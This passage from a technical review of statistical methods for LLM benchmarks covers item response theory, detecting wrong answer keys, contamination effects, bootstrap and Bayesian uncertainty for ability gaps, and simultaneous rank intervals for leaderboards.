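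In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the 4PL to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They first estimated the models' abilities from items that agreed with the overall ranking. They then kept those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, with a ceiling of 1 and with a ceiling of 0. If the fit with a ceiling of 0 is better, stronger models are more likely to reject the official answer, which suggests that the key is wrong.

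The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 4.6%. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong keys. The share of flagged items ranged from under 1% in a set of school mathematics questions to 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, a test for models that judge other models' answers. Common causes were mechanical labelling rules and errors copied from older datasets.

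These success rates depend partly on AI judgment, because Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' opinions on each key. If strong models share a misconception, the method and the check can be wrong about the same key. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the flags to choose items for human review, not to correct keys automatically. The method also works better with a larger panel. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong keys when the panel included all 114 models, compared with 90% for 29 models and 71% for seven.

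Wrong keys can also reveal contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark's answers in training. A model that has learned the key will give the official answer even when that answer is wrong. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have learned the same labelling habits in some other way, and its training data are not public, so this doesn't prove contamination.

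Contamination moves the estimate without widening the interval. If a model with 70% accuracy has memorised 5% of the answers, its score rises by about 1.5 points. On MMLU, where a lead of 1.1 points is enough to separate two models near 70%, that rise would look like a real difference in ability.

### Items that change with the developer or the protocol

All the latent factor models considered so far give an item the same parameters for every AI model. Test researchers check this assumption by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same ability have different chances of success on an item.

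Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. They sorted the models into three ability bands and compared the two groups' results on each item within the bands. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no group differences and recorded the largest difference in each. Thirteen of the 398 items exceeded the threshold when they matched models on a single overall ability, but only one did when they matched models on ability for the relevant type of item.

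The simplest explanation is that the developers' models have different strengths across the three types, which a single ability can't represent. But each type-specific ability is estimated from the items being tested, so it may also absorb real differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Models from the same developer also aren't independent, which may have increased the number of flagged items.

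This kind of check can't detect an advantage that is equal on every item. If a grader gave extra credit for one developer's style by the same amount on every item, that developer's models would appear more able, and no single item would stand out.

Evaluation protocols can shift results in the same way. Jo and Wilson argue that phrasing, sampling settings and context change AI performance systematically, whereas most theories of ability treat such deviations as random noise.

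Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts when they combined two sources of MMLU results. The Open LLM Leaderboard provided the probability that each model assigned to the correct option, and HELM provided right-or-wrong marks for generated answers. Of the 6,544 model entries, 6,465 appeared only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate 2PL model to each of the 57 subjects.

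For the 22 models with both kinds of result, the HELM marks tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference comes from the response format. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 60%, it scores 1 on HELM but 0.6 on the other leaderboard. When Takayama and Shimizu marked the most probable option right or wrong, the average accuracy was much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects.

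With the item parameters fixed, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.13 using the probabilities, 0.50 using the marks and 0.18 using both. None of these includes the shift between protocols. If A's result comes from one leaderboard and B's from the other, the estimated gap between them includes the full shift. If both results come from the same leaderboard, the part of the shift common to both models cancels, but the part that differs between them remains.

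The application also shows how much a 2PL ability can depend on the calibration sample. In college mathematics, 58 of the 100 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. Across MMLU, 3,697 of 14,042 items (26%) did. An item with zero discrimination has no weight in the ability estimate, so a comparison in college mathematics uses only 42 questions.

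Takayama and Shimizu describe the mathematics subjects with the lowest discriminations as relatively difficult for the models in the sample. If nearly all of those models were guessing on an item, it may still separate newer models well, but a fixed weight of zero would ignore the newer models' answers. A zero can also hide a wrong answer key, because the fit doesn't allow negative discriminations and an item on which stronger models do worse ends up at zero.

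### The case for simple models

A latent factor model with more parameters can match the true process more closely, but the analyst has to estimate those parameters, often from only a few dozen AI models. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared the Rasch model, the 2PL and the 3PL on 22 datasets with 172 AI models. The 2PL and 3PL did not predict held-out answers better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few AI models to estimate their extra parameters well.

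On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that, with one ability, the Rasch model had a log-loss of 0.330 and the 2PL 0.470. This is weak evidence against the 2PL. Their AIC values imply that the 2PL also fitted the training answers much worse than the Rasch model did. Since the Rasch model is a 2PL with equal discriminations, the best-fitting 2PL can't fit those answers worse. The estimation method probably caused the poor fit. Stewart and colleagues used py-irt, a package that Qu and colleagues had found inaccurate in simulations.

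The 2PL has more support when the fit is regularised. AIC favoured it over the Rasch model on all eight safety benchmarks. BIC, which penalises each parameter more heavily, favoured the Rasch model on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to this penalty, because the estimated discriminations vary so much.

However, large discriminations are hard to estimate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and chose the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, the estimated discrimination of those items in the other half was only 28% as large. With prior distributions on the item parameters, the figure was 68%.

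The Rasch model has a further advantage when two models are compared on the same items. If the 2PL is correct and all discriminations are positive, the more able model has a better chance on every item, so its expected number of right answers is higher. The Rasch model then ranks the pair correctly if there are enough items, even though its curves are wrong.

Equal weights reduce precision. If half the items have a discrimination of 0.5 and half have 1.5, all with difficulty 0, equal weights require 25% more items than the correct weights to compare two models of average ability with the same precision. But estimating the weights also adds error. Under the earlier assumptions about calibration, the two losses of precision are equal at about 25 independent calibration models. With fewer, equal weights are more precise, while with hundreds the 2PL is clearly better.

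The number of abilities can matter much more than whether the model includes discriminations. In Stewart and colleagues' analysis, going from one ability to three reduced the Rasch model's log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, and then adding discriminations reduced it only to 0.258. The gain from extra abilities was smaller across Truong and colleagues' 22 datasets. With one ability per AI model, a random right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a random wrong one 83% of the time. With a separate ability for each dataset, this rose to 87%. Truong and colleagues considered one ability adequate, which is reasonable for predicting answers but doesn't guarantee the right order for two particular AI models.

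### Checks of fit

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that analysts who use a single ability need to validate that it drives most of the answers. Several checks are available, and each can miss certain faults:

| Check | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of held-out answers | Missing abilities, too many parameters | A reversed order between two models |
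| Factor analysis of the items | Several abilities | Extra abilities, when there are few models |
| Correlations between residuals | Items with shared content | Weak dependence across a long test |
| Differential item functioning | Items that favour one group of models | An equal advantage on every item |
| Person fit | A model with an unusual pattern of answers | A uniform change in behaviour |
| Floor and ceiling for each item | Guessing, wrong keys | An error that all strong models share |

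Predictive accuracy is the most general check, but a model that predicts almost as well as a better one can still get a comparison badly wrong. In the example with mathematics and coding, using two abilities instead of one lowers the log-loss only from 0.665 to 0.638, even though the one-ability model can rank A and B in the wrong order. Most of the predictive power may also come from the items. Truong and colleagues found that item difficulty alone accounted for much of it, because their data had about a thousand times as many questions as models.

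Factor analysis looks for patterns in the correlations between items. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, the largest component explained 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 21% in high school mathematics, so the assumption of a single ability is more doubtful for mathematics. These percentages can be compared only between data of the same kind. In a simulation with exactly one ability, the largest component explained 100% of the variation when the data were probabilities and 49% when they were right-or-wrong marks. An analyst who expected a figure near 100% from marks would wrongly conclude that there were several abilities.

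Person-fit statistics compare the likelihood of a model's row of answers with the likelihood expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and solves hard ones gets a low value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested such a statistic by instructing models to be as cautious as possible. At a threshold that flagged 10% of normal models, it caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious in only one category of harm. It caught 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like a different ability.

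Person fit would also miss the problem with A and B. When all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, every row with the same number of right answers has the same likelihood, whether those answers are in mathematics or coding.

The gaps in each subject, used earlier to get a standard error for new subjects, also provide a simple check on a particular comparison. A leads B by 23 points in mathematics and trails by 23 points in coding. When the gaps differ in sign, the analyst can report both, along with the mix of items at which the order changes. If A leads by g in one subject and trails by h in the other, the models tie when the first subject makes up h/(g + h) of the items, which is one half here.

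## Would a bootstrap or a Bayesian posterior do better?

The delta method needs a covariance matrix and relies on a straight-line approximation. A bootstrap replaces both with repeated refitting, and a Bayesian posterior replaces them with random draws of the abilities and item parameters. If two models score 72% and 70% on 500 items, with independent answers and a weak prior, all three methods give a standard error close to 0.139 for the difference in estimated ability. Their results differ when there are few models, scores are nearly perfect, or answers are dependent.

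### Bootstrap schemes

A bootstrap imitates repetitions of the study by building new tables of answers from the old one. To resample items, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw J item columns at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the abilities and item parameters to the new table.
3. Put the results on the same scale as before and record the gap θ̂_A − θ̂_B.
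4. Repeat several hundred times.

The standard deviation of the recorded gaps is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval. Takayama and Shimizu's analytical standard errors agreed with a bootstrap in simulations. They apply the same normalisation in every refit; otherwise, arbitrary changes of scale would count as error.

Item resampling captures the error from drawing new items of the same kind. It keeps each item's column of marks whole, so the standard error also reflects how often A and B fail together. In the example with 320 shared successes, the standard error is about 0.081. Resampling single marks would break up the pairs and give 0.139. If items share a passage, the analyst should draw whole passages, just as Jo and Wilson keep all prompt variants of an item together. Item resampling also captures errors in the item parameters if they are independent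 between items, because each item's error stays with its column.

To resample models, the analyst keeps A and B in every table and draws the N calibration models with replacement. Each refit produces new item parameters, which the analyst uses to rescore A's and B's actual answers. The spread of the resulting ability gaps measures only calibration error, so the analyst has to add the variance from A's and B's own answers. If the calibration sample contains families of related models, the analyst should draw whole families.

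The opposite shortcut is to resample the answers but keep the calibration fixed. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a study of 889 datasets, treats a standard error of this kind as a lower bound.

Resampling models works poorly when there are few of them. A resample of 14 models contains only about nine different ones. If exactly one of the 14 failed an item, 35% of the resamples leave that model out. In those resamples, the item's estimated difficulty is infinite unless A or B failed it.

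A bootstrap can resample both models and items. Owen studied this scheme in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) for tables such as film ratings, where rows and columns are both samples. Peter McCullagh had proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for such data. Owen found that resampling rows and columns separately slightly overestimates the variance of an average, while resampling single cells can greatly underestimate it. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, such as models, items and prompts.

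The excess comes mainly from noise in individual cells, which Owen's formula counts three times. When the ability gap is estimated with A and B held fixed, noise in their own answers is counted once, but noise in the calibration models' answers is counted about three times. This hardly matters with hundreds of calibration models, but with a dozen it can make the interval noticeably too wide.

A parametric bootstrap simulates new answers instead. For each model and item, the analyst draws a 1 with the fitted probability P(right) and a 0 otherwise, then refits. This accounts for chance in the answers of A, B and the calibration models together, but only under the latent factor model's assumptions. If A and B fail on the same items more often than that model predicts, the simulated answers won't reproduce the pattern, so the standard error in the example with 320 shared successes is again 0.139.

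*Variational Estimation for Multidimensional Generalized Partial Credit Model* (2024) uses 50 simulated datasets to get standard errors for item parameters. A standard error is uncertain by about 10% with 50 refits and about 5% with 200. Percentile intervals need more refits because they depend on the few most extreme gaps.

Simulating answers can also reveal bias that resampling items can't. When an analyst estimated the gap between models scoring 72% and 70% from those two models alone, joint maximum likelihood gave 0.194 instead of 0.097. Refits to resampled items would centre on 0.194, so they wouldn't reveal the error. If the analyst instead simulated answers with a known gap of 0.194, the refits would centre on 0.388, showing that the method doubles the gap. The analyst could then halve the original estimate to correct it.

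None of these schemes solves the problem of near-perfect scores. If A solves 49 of 50 items, 36% of item resamples leave out the one item it missed and make its estimated ability infinite. If A solves all 50, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap shows no variation in A's score.

### Reading a gap from posterior draws

A full Bayesian analysis gives every unknown a prior distribution and combines the priors with the answers:

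p(θ, a, b | answers) ∝ p(answers | θ, a, b) · p(θ) · p(a) · p(b).

Markov chain Monte Carlo then produces thousands of draws from this posterior. Each draw is a complete set of abilities and item parameters that is plausible given the data. The analyst subtracts B's ability from A's within each draw and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval. If A is ahead in 3,040 of 4,000 draws, the posterior probability that A is better is 76%.

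Subtracting one model's ability from the other's within each posterior draw lets shared item errors cancel, as in multiple imputation. This method doesn't use a straight-line approximation, so the interval can be lopsided, and the prior keeps it finite even after a perfect score.

The drawback is that the prior can supply much of the information when there are few models. Suppose an item has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, and the prior for the discrimination is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3. Twelve calibration models supply about 1.7 units of information about the discrimination, while the prior supplies 11.1, or 87% of the total. With 200 models, the prior's share falls to 28%.

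With a hierarchical prior, the analyst estimates the spread of the item parameters from the data instead of fixing it in advance. This works well for items, since even a table with 14 models may have hundreds of them, but less well for the spread of abilities, since there are only 14 models to estimate it from.

Hierarchical priors can also make the standard errors of single abilities too large. In *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes*, the typical error of a 2PL ability on a 10-item test was about 0.6 whichever prior was used. The reported standard error was 0.59 with a prior that matched the true distribution but 1.37 with a hierarchical one. With 40 items, the hierarchical prior still gave standard errors almost twice the actual error. Some of this excess may be uncertainty about the scale as a whole, which would largely cancel in a difference between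 two abilities, but the study's figures for single abilities can't confirm this.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a Bayesian framework and software for AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reading benchmarks, with between 257 and 3,498 questions each.

Their statistical model has no item parameters. It describes the log-odds of a right answer as a sum of nested effects:

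log-odds = overall mean + model effect + domain effect + benchmark effect.

The effects at each level come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is also unknown. This pulls extreme results towards their group's average, especially results based on few questions. Statisticians call this partial pooling. By default, the software runs four separate chains of 2,000 to 4,000 draws each, after 2,000 warm-up steps. Analysts then check that the chains agree.

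On DS-1000, a data science benchmark, the 95% intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. If the two posteriors are roughly independent, GPT-4o's lead is about 13 points, with an interval of 9 to 17.

Luettgau and colleagues don't compute that interval. They conclude that two models differ if their separate intervals don't overlap, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the same rule for its own Bayesian method. The rule is as overcautious for posterior intervals as for confidence intervals, and it is unnecessary because the difference can be computed directly from the posterior draws.

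HiBayES also treats two models as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. This is a more serious mistake, because two models that each solve 5 of 10 questions have identical intervals, yet the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±44 points. A claim of equivalence requires the interval for the difference to lie within a margin that the evaluator considers negligible.

The nested effects let the gap between models vary across benchmarks, which a single ability can't do. But each model gets its own benchmark effects, with no shared effect for a benchmark that is hard for every model, so shared difficulty adds uncertainty to the overall gap when it should cancel. Counting right answers per benchmark also discards which questions both models solved.

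The prior needs particular care in this example. It puts about 95% of its weight on standard deviations between models below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. With two models, the data can hardly correct that assumption. Suppose A solves 12 and B solves 8 of 20 questions, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. A simplified calculation with a fixed standard deviation between models gives:

| Standard deviation between models | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Chance that B is better |
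|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.23 to 0.31 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.48 to 1.82 | 13% |

The narrower interval comes from the prior, since the 40 answers are the same in both rows. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the choice of prior matters most. They advise analysts to check what the prior implies before fitting the model. Repeating the comparison with a wider prior would show how much the result depends on the prior.

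Their treatment of repeated runs is more convincing. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, models usually either passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all. A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success probability for each task from a beta distribution, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. Attempts at the same task have correlation 1/(φ + 1), where φ is the concentration of the beta distribution. With φ = 1, ten attempts at a task carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

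### One extra fit instead of a matrix

A 2PL fit of 12 models to 29,309 items has 58,630 parameters, so its full covariance matrix has about 3.4 billion entries. The implicit delta method of Kallus and McInerney gets the variance of one gap without computing the matrix. The analyst adds a small multiple λ of the gap to the log-likelihood, refits, and calculates

Var(gap) ≈ (new gap − old gap)/λ.

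This works because the added term pushes the estimates towards a larger gap, and the curvature of the log-likelihood limits how far they move. If H is the curvature matrix and ∇g the gradient of the gap, the estimates move by about λH⁻¹∇g. The gap therefore grows by about λ∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g, which is λ times the delta-method variance.

For 72% against 70% with known item parameters, refitting with λ = 1 has the same effect as giving A one more right answer and B one fewer. The scores change from 360 and 350 to 361 and 349, and the gap in estimated ability grows from 0.0972 to 0.1166. The increase of 0.0194 is the variance, and its square root is again 0.139.

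When the item parameters are estimated, the refit must re-estimate them too, or the variance leaves out their error. Under the 2PL, the refit must also keep the unit of the scale fixed, because otherwise stretching the scale could widen the gap without limit. K + 1 fits are enough to get all the covariances among K abilities.

In tests on four classification tasks with small neural networks, Kallus and McInerney found that their method ran 18 to 29 times faster than a bootstrap with 50 refits. This speedup matters less for the Rasch model and the 2PL, because the curvature between different items is zero, so an analyst can eliminate the items one at a time and invert only a small matrix for the abilities. The method is more useful for neural estimators, provided training has reached a stable optimum.

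This method shares the delta method's weaknesses. It uses the inverse curvature rather than the sandwich covariance, so it ignores dependence between A's and B's answers. λ also has to be small when a score is nearly perfect. If A has solved 49 of 50 items, setting λ = 1 has the same effect as adding the missing right answer, which makes A's estimated ability infinite.

### Two separated pairs out of 66

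Kallus and McInerney point out that the delta method can be seen as a special case of the Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Mandujano Reyes used this approximation in Laplace-PSN-IRT and found that only 2 of the 66 pairs among 12 models reached a 95% posterior probability that one model was better.

The published abilities allow a rough estimate of this posterior's width. A quarter of the models are at or below −1.64 and a quarter are at or above 3.47, which gives nine pairs with gaps of at least 5.1. At least seven of those pairs were not separated. If the posterior is normal, the gap in each unseparated pair must have a standard deviation of more than 5.1/1.645, or 3.1.

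This seems far too wide, given the earlier limit of about 0.4 percentage points on the standard error of an accuracy gap. That limit is √(0.5/29,309), because each model's mark on an item has a variance of at most 1/4. It assumes that every model answered every item. If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, the standard error is smaller.

The data come from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately included four weak models, such as Vicuna-7B, alongside eight strong ones. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across all twelve models and about 3 points across the strong ones. If the weak models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap between the two groups would be about 40 points, or roughly a hundred standard errors. Yet at least 30 of the 32 strong-weak pairs were not separated.

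Some pairs of strong models are probably too close to call. If the strong models' accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, about four of their 28 pairs would differ by less than the 0.8 points needed for significance, far fewer than 64.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also estimated the abilities separately from two subsets of their test data, and the two rankings agreed on every pair. This would be very unlikely if chance errors were as large as the posterior implies. The subsets may share errors in the item parameters, but such errors can't explain the excess width, because the posterior for the abilities holds the item parameters fixed, which should make it narrower.

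A reader who cares about new benchmarks, rather than more items from these 11, may need a wide interval, because a model's lead could vary a good deal between benchmarks. But Laplace-PSN-IRT gives each model a single ability and has no term for this variation, so its interval would be the right width for new benchmarks only by coincidence. The result of 2 in 66 is therefore weak evidence that these models are hard to tell apart.

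### Good predictions and poor intervals

Mandujano Reyes tested the posterior on 5,000 held-out answers. If its predictions are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being right should be right. When only the abilities were drawn from the posterior, the predicted and actual percentages differed by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points.

This is predictive calibration, and it can be good even when the intervals for ability have poor coverage. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 and an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If the posterior standard deviation of the ability is 0.2, the predicted chance of success is 99%. If it is 2, the predicted chance is about 97%. The interval for the ability is ten times as wide, but the prediction changes by less than the discrepancy accepted in the validation.

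A posterior that is too narrow can also pass a test of how well it predicts held-out answers. Mandujano Reyes obtained a log-loss of 0.258 on these answers when drawing abilities from the posterior, and 0.285 when using only point estimates, which amount to intervals of zero width. Such intervals would almost never contain the true gap, yet the point estimates predicted single answers nearly as well. Most of the uncertainty about one answer remains even when the ability is known exactly, but most of it averages out when a gap is estimated from thousands of answers.

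To test coverage, an analyst needs to know the true gap. They can simulate answers from fitted parameters, compute the interval for A − B in each simulated table, and count how often it contains the gap used in the simulation. A cruder check, which works on real data, is to split the items at random into two halves and estimate the gap from each. If the full-data standard error is right, the difference between the two estimates should have a standard deviation of about twice that error, or about 6 units for a standard error of 3.1.

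### Choosing a method

When two models have answered hundreds of the same items and score well below 100%, the delta method with a sandwich covariance is usually enough, and resampling the items is a good check on it. A Bayesian posterior is worth the extra work when there are few models or scores are nearly perfect, if the evaluator also reports how the result changes with the prior.

| Method | Cost | Near-perfect scores | Error in the item parameters |
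|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | One fit and a covariance matrix | Unreliable; no result for a perfect score | Included if the matrix covers the item parameters |
| Implicit delta method | Two fits per gap | As above, and λ must be small | Included if the refit can change the item parameters |
| Resampling items | Hundreds of fits | Some refits have infinite abilities | Included if independent between items |
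| Resampling models | Hundreds of fits | A's and B's scores never vary | The only error included |
| Simulating answers | Hundreds of fits | Some refits have infinite abilities | Included if the latent factor model is right |
| Bayesian posterior | One long sampling run | Finite, but sensitive to the prior | Included if abilities and items are drawn jointly |

All of these methods estimate uncertainty in the gap as the chosen latent factor model defines it. In the example with separate mathematics and coding abilities, a benchmark with 60% mathematics items gave A a lead of 0.20. Resampling its 10,000 items within each subject, or drawing from a posterior with one ability per model, would give nearly the same narrow interval for that lead, even though B is better at coding.

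## How do uncertain differences become a ranking?

A ranking of 20 models orders 190 pairs. Suppose all 20 are equally able, and an analyst computes a separate 95% interval for the difference in ability between each pair. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding zero, so on average 9.5 pairs will appear to differ. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, there is a 92% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ.

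Sorting also favours lucky models. If each of the 20 ability estimates has a standard error of 0.1, the highest one is too high by 0.19 on average, and the usual 95% interval around it contains that model's true ability only 60% of the time. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that this bias is worst when many close competitors could have come first. A simple remedy is to widen the intervals from ±1.96 to about ±3.02 standard errors, so that all 20 contain their models' true abilities at once 95% of the time. The interval for whichever model comes first is then reliable too. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives that model a narrower interval by largely ignoring models too far behind to have won by luck. If one model is far ahead of the rest, this method gives it an interval of the usual width.

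The top-ranked model can be a good choice even if its estimate is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the bias in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. With 20 equally able models, the bias is 0.19 but the regret is zero.

### Counting better and worse models

To get a rank interval, the analyst counts models. With N models and rank 1 as the best,

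best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are reliably better

worst possible rank = N − number of models that are reliably worse.

One model is reliably better than another if the interval for their difference lies entirely above zero. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) warns against inferring ranks from separate intervals for each model.

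Take five models with the invented abilities below. Each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.10, so each difference has a standard error of 0.141. The three columns of rank intervals use different critical values in place of 1.96:

| Model | Estimated ability | One pair at a time (1.96) | One model at a time (2.44) | All models at once (2.73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
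| B | 1.28 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 1.15 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| D | 0.79 | 4 | 4 | 3–5 |
| E | 0.43 | 5 | 5 | 4–5 |

When models are compared one pair at a time, a gap counts as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.141 = 0.28. A's lead of 0.32 over B passes this test, but that doesn't establish A as the clear winner, because all ten pairwise intervals contain their true differences at once only about 71% of the time.

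The correction for all pairs divides the error in each of the ten differences by its standard error and uses the largest result. This stays below 2.73 in 95% of repetitions, so the threshold rises to 0.39 and A's lead over B no longer exceeds it. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) proves that the resulting rank intervals are valid. If all ten intervals for the differences contain the true values, every order they establish is correct, so every rank interval contains the true rank.

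The value 2.73 applies to five independent estimates with equal errors. For other cases, *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find the critical value by simulation. The analyst draws a set of errors from a normal distribution with covariance matrix V, divides the difference between each pair of errors by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value. The critical value is the 95th percentile of these maxima over many draws. Both the draws and the standard errors account for the covariances between models.

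### Coverage for one model and for all

The column for one model at a time applies when a developer wants to know only where its own model ranks. This requires only the four comparisons that involve that model, and a critical value of 2.44 is enough. The model's rank interval then contains its true rank at least 95% of the time, which is called marginal coverage. Simultaneous coverage means that all five rank intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time.

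Neuhof and Benjamini point out that marginal coverage is not enough for a reader who selects a model after seeing the ranking. Readers need simultaneous coverage if they ask about whichever model ranked first, or if their decision depends on the order of several models.

Bootstrap rank intervals avoid these calculations but can be unreliable when models are tied. To build them, the analyst resamples the items, ranks the models each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of each model's ranks. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*), bootstrap intervals had 98% coverage when no models were tied but only 66% when some were. Intervals from corrected pairwise tests had 98% coverage even with ties.

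The bootstrap fails because models with equal true ability still differ by chance in the original estimates, and resampling treats those differences as real. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) found a similar weakness in another simulation-based method, which reached its stated coverage only when the true means were far enough apart. Both methods are therefore least reliable when models are closely matched, which is when a leaderboard's error bars matter most.

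### Rank intervals from a latent factor model

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, derived simultaneous rank intervals for abilities that are estimated together with the item parameters. They use a generalized latent factor model, which also covers counts and other kinds of data. For right-or-wrong marks it is the earlier form with several abilities,

P(right) = σ(ζ + xᵀy),

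with x for a model's abilities, y for an item's weights and ζ in place of −b. Some answers may be missing, provided that each one is observed independently with the same probability. A leaderboard that tests new models on only some of its benchmarks breaks this condition, and so does an adaptive test.

With several abilities, the axes can be rotated without changing any prediction, so a ranking on one ability has no meaning until the analyst fixes the rotation. Huang and Gu choose the rotation with Varimax, a method for finding axes on which each item depends on only a few abilities. Their guarantee for ranks requires that the data determine this rotation accurately.

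Their central theorem approximates the error in each model's abilities:

x̂ − x ≈ H⁻¹ Σ (mark − P)y, with H = Σ P(1 − P)yyᵀ.

Both sums run over the items the model answered. With a single ability, this is the earlier result that the error equals the accumulated luck divided by the Fisher information. Each ability estimate is therefore approximately normal, with the variance it would have if the item parameters were known.

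The theorem extends the delta method by showing that the approximation holds for all models at once. We need this to make a statement about the largest of many differences. The theorem also applies to the estimates that Huang and Gu's algorithm produces. This matters because the likelihood can have false peaks when answers are missing, so a theorem about the best possible fit may not describe what the software finds. Their algorithm gets close to the right solution with two matrix decompositions and a refinement step, then improves the estimates by gradient descent.

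The simplified form of the theorem assumes many models and a similarly large number of items, so errors in the item parameters can still matter when the calibration sample is small.

To find the critical value, Huang and Gu use a multiplier bootstrap, which requires no refitting:

1. Compute every model's residuals, the differences between its marks and their fitted probabilities.
2. Draw one standard normal number for each item and multiply all residuals on that item by it.
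3. Put the results into the error formula to get a simulated error for every ability.
4. Divide the difference between each pair's simulated errors by the pair's standard error, and keep the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 95th percentile.

Counting better and worse models as before, following *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022), then gives an interval for each model's rank. These intervals simultaneously contain all the true ranks with probability at least 95%, apart from an error that vanishes as the table grows.

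The standard error of the difference between two models' estimated abilities is √(Var(x̂_A) + Var(x̂_B)). This formula omits covariance, so the standard error is too large for related models that tend to fail together.

### Full coverage, at a price

Huang and Gu simulated 1,500 items and 2,000 models with two abilities each, and repeated each setting 200 times. The table shows how the results changed with the share of answers observed. A model's rank interval contains one position for the model itself and one for every model it can't be separated from, so the column for pairs without a clear order can be calculated from the average interval width.

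| Answers observed | Average width of a rank interval | Pairs without a clear order | Coverage of all ranks | Coverage of all unobserved entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,444 positions | 72% | 100% | 79.5% |
| 30% | 768 | 38% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 590 | 29% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 498 | 25% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 438 | 22% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the coverage of simultaneous intervals for the probability of a right answer wherever an answer was missing. Coverage fell to 79.5% when each model had only about 150 observed answers, which suggests that the large-sample approximation is poor in that setting. The rank intervals still had full coverage there, but they spanned almost three quarters of the leaderboard on average, so their coverage is weak evidence that the underlying standard errors were right.

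Coverage of 100% at a nominal 95% means the rank intervals are wider than necessary. The critical value makes the intervals for differences wide enough that, at the nominal 95% level, they all contain the true differences at once. But a rank interval can be right even when some of them don't. If A's true lead over B is 2.0 and the interval runs from 2.1 to 2.9, the interval excludes the true lead but still puts A above B. Only pairs with nearly equal abilities are likely to be ranked in the wrong order.

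### The Metabench application

Huang and Gu also applied the method to Metabench, a short benchmark assembled from six older ones. Their table contains 5,055 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 858 items, with no missing answers. They fitted three abilities and named them after the items with the largest weights:

- Quantitative reasoning: GSM8K.
- Procedural commonsense: HellaSwag and WinoGrande.
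- Misconception resistance: TruthfulQA.

Huang and Gu report simultaneous rank intervals for the five models with the highest estimates of each ability. All of these intervals include rank one, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions. They conclude that the data do not support a decisive ranking among the leading models.

The application uses old models, with results collected before Metabench was published in 2025, so it shows how the method behaves but not which models lead now.

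The number of comparisons helps explain why the intervals are so wide. With 5,055 models there are about 12.8 million pairs, and correcting for all of them requires a critical value of about 5.8 if the errors are independent. Suppose ability is estimated from 240 items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a model solves 90% of them. In a single planned comparison, it would be reliably better than a rival that solved less than about 84%. With the correction for all pairs, the rival would have to solve less than about 67%.

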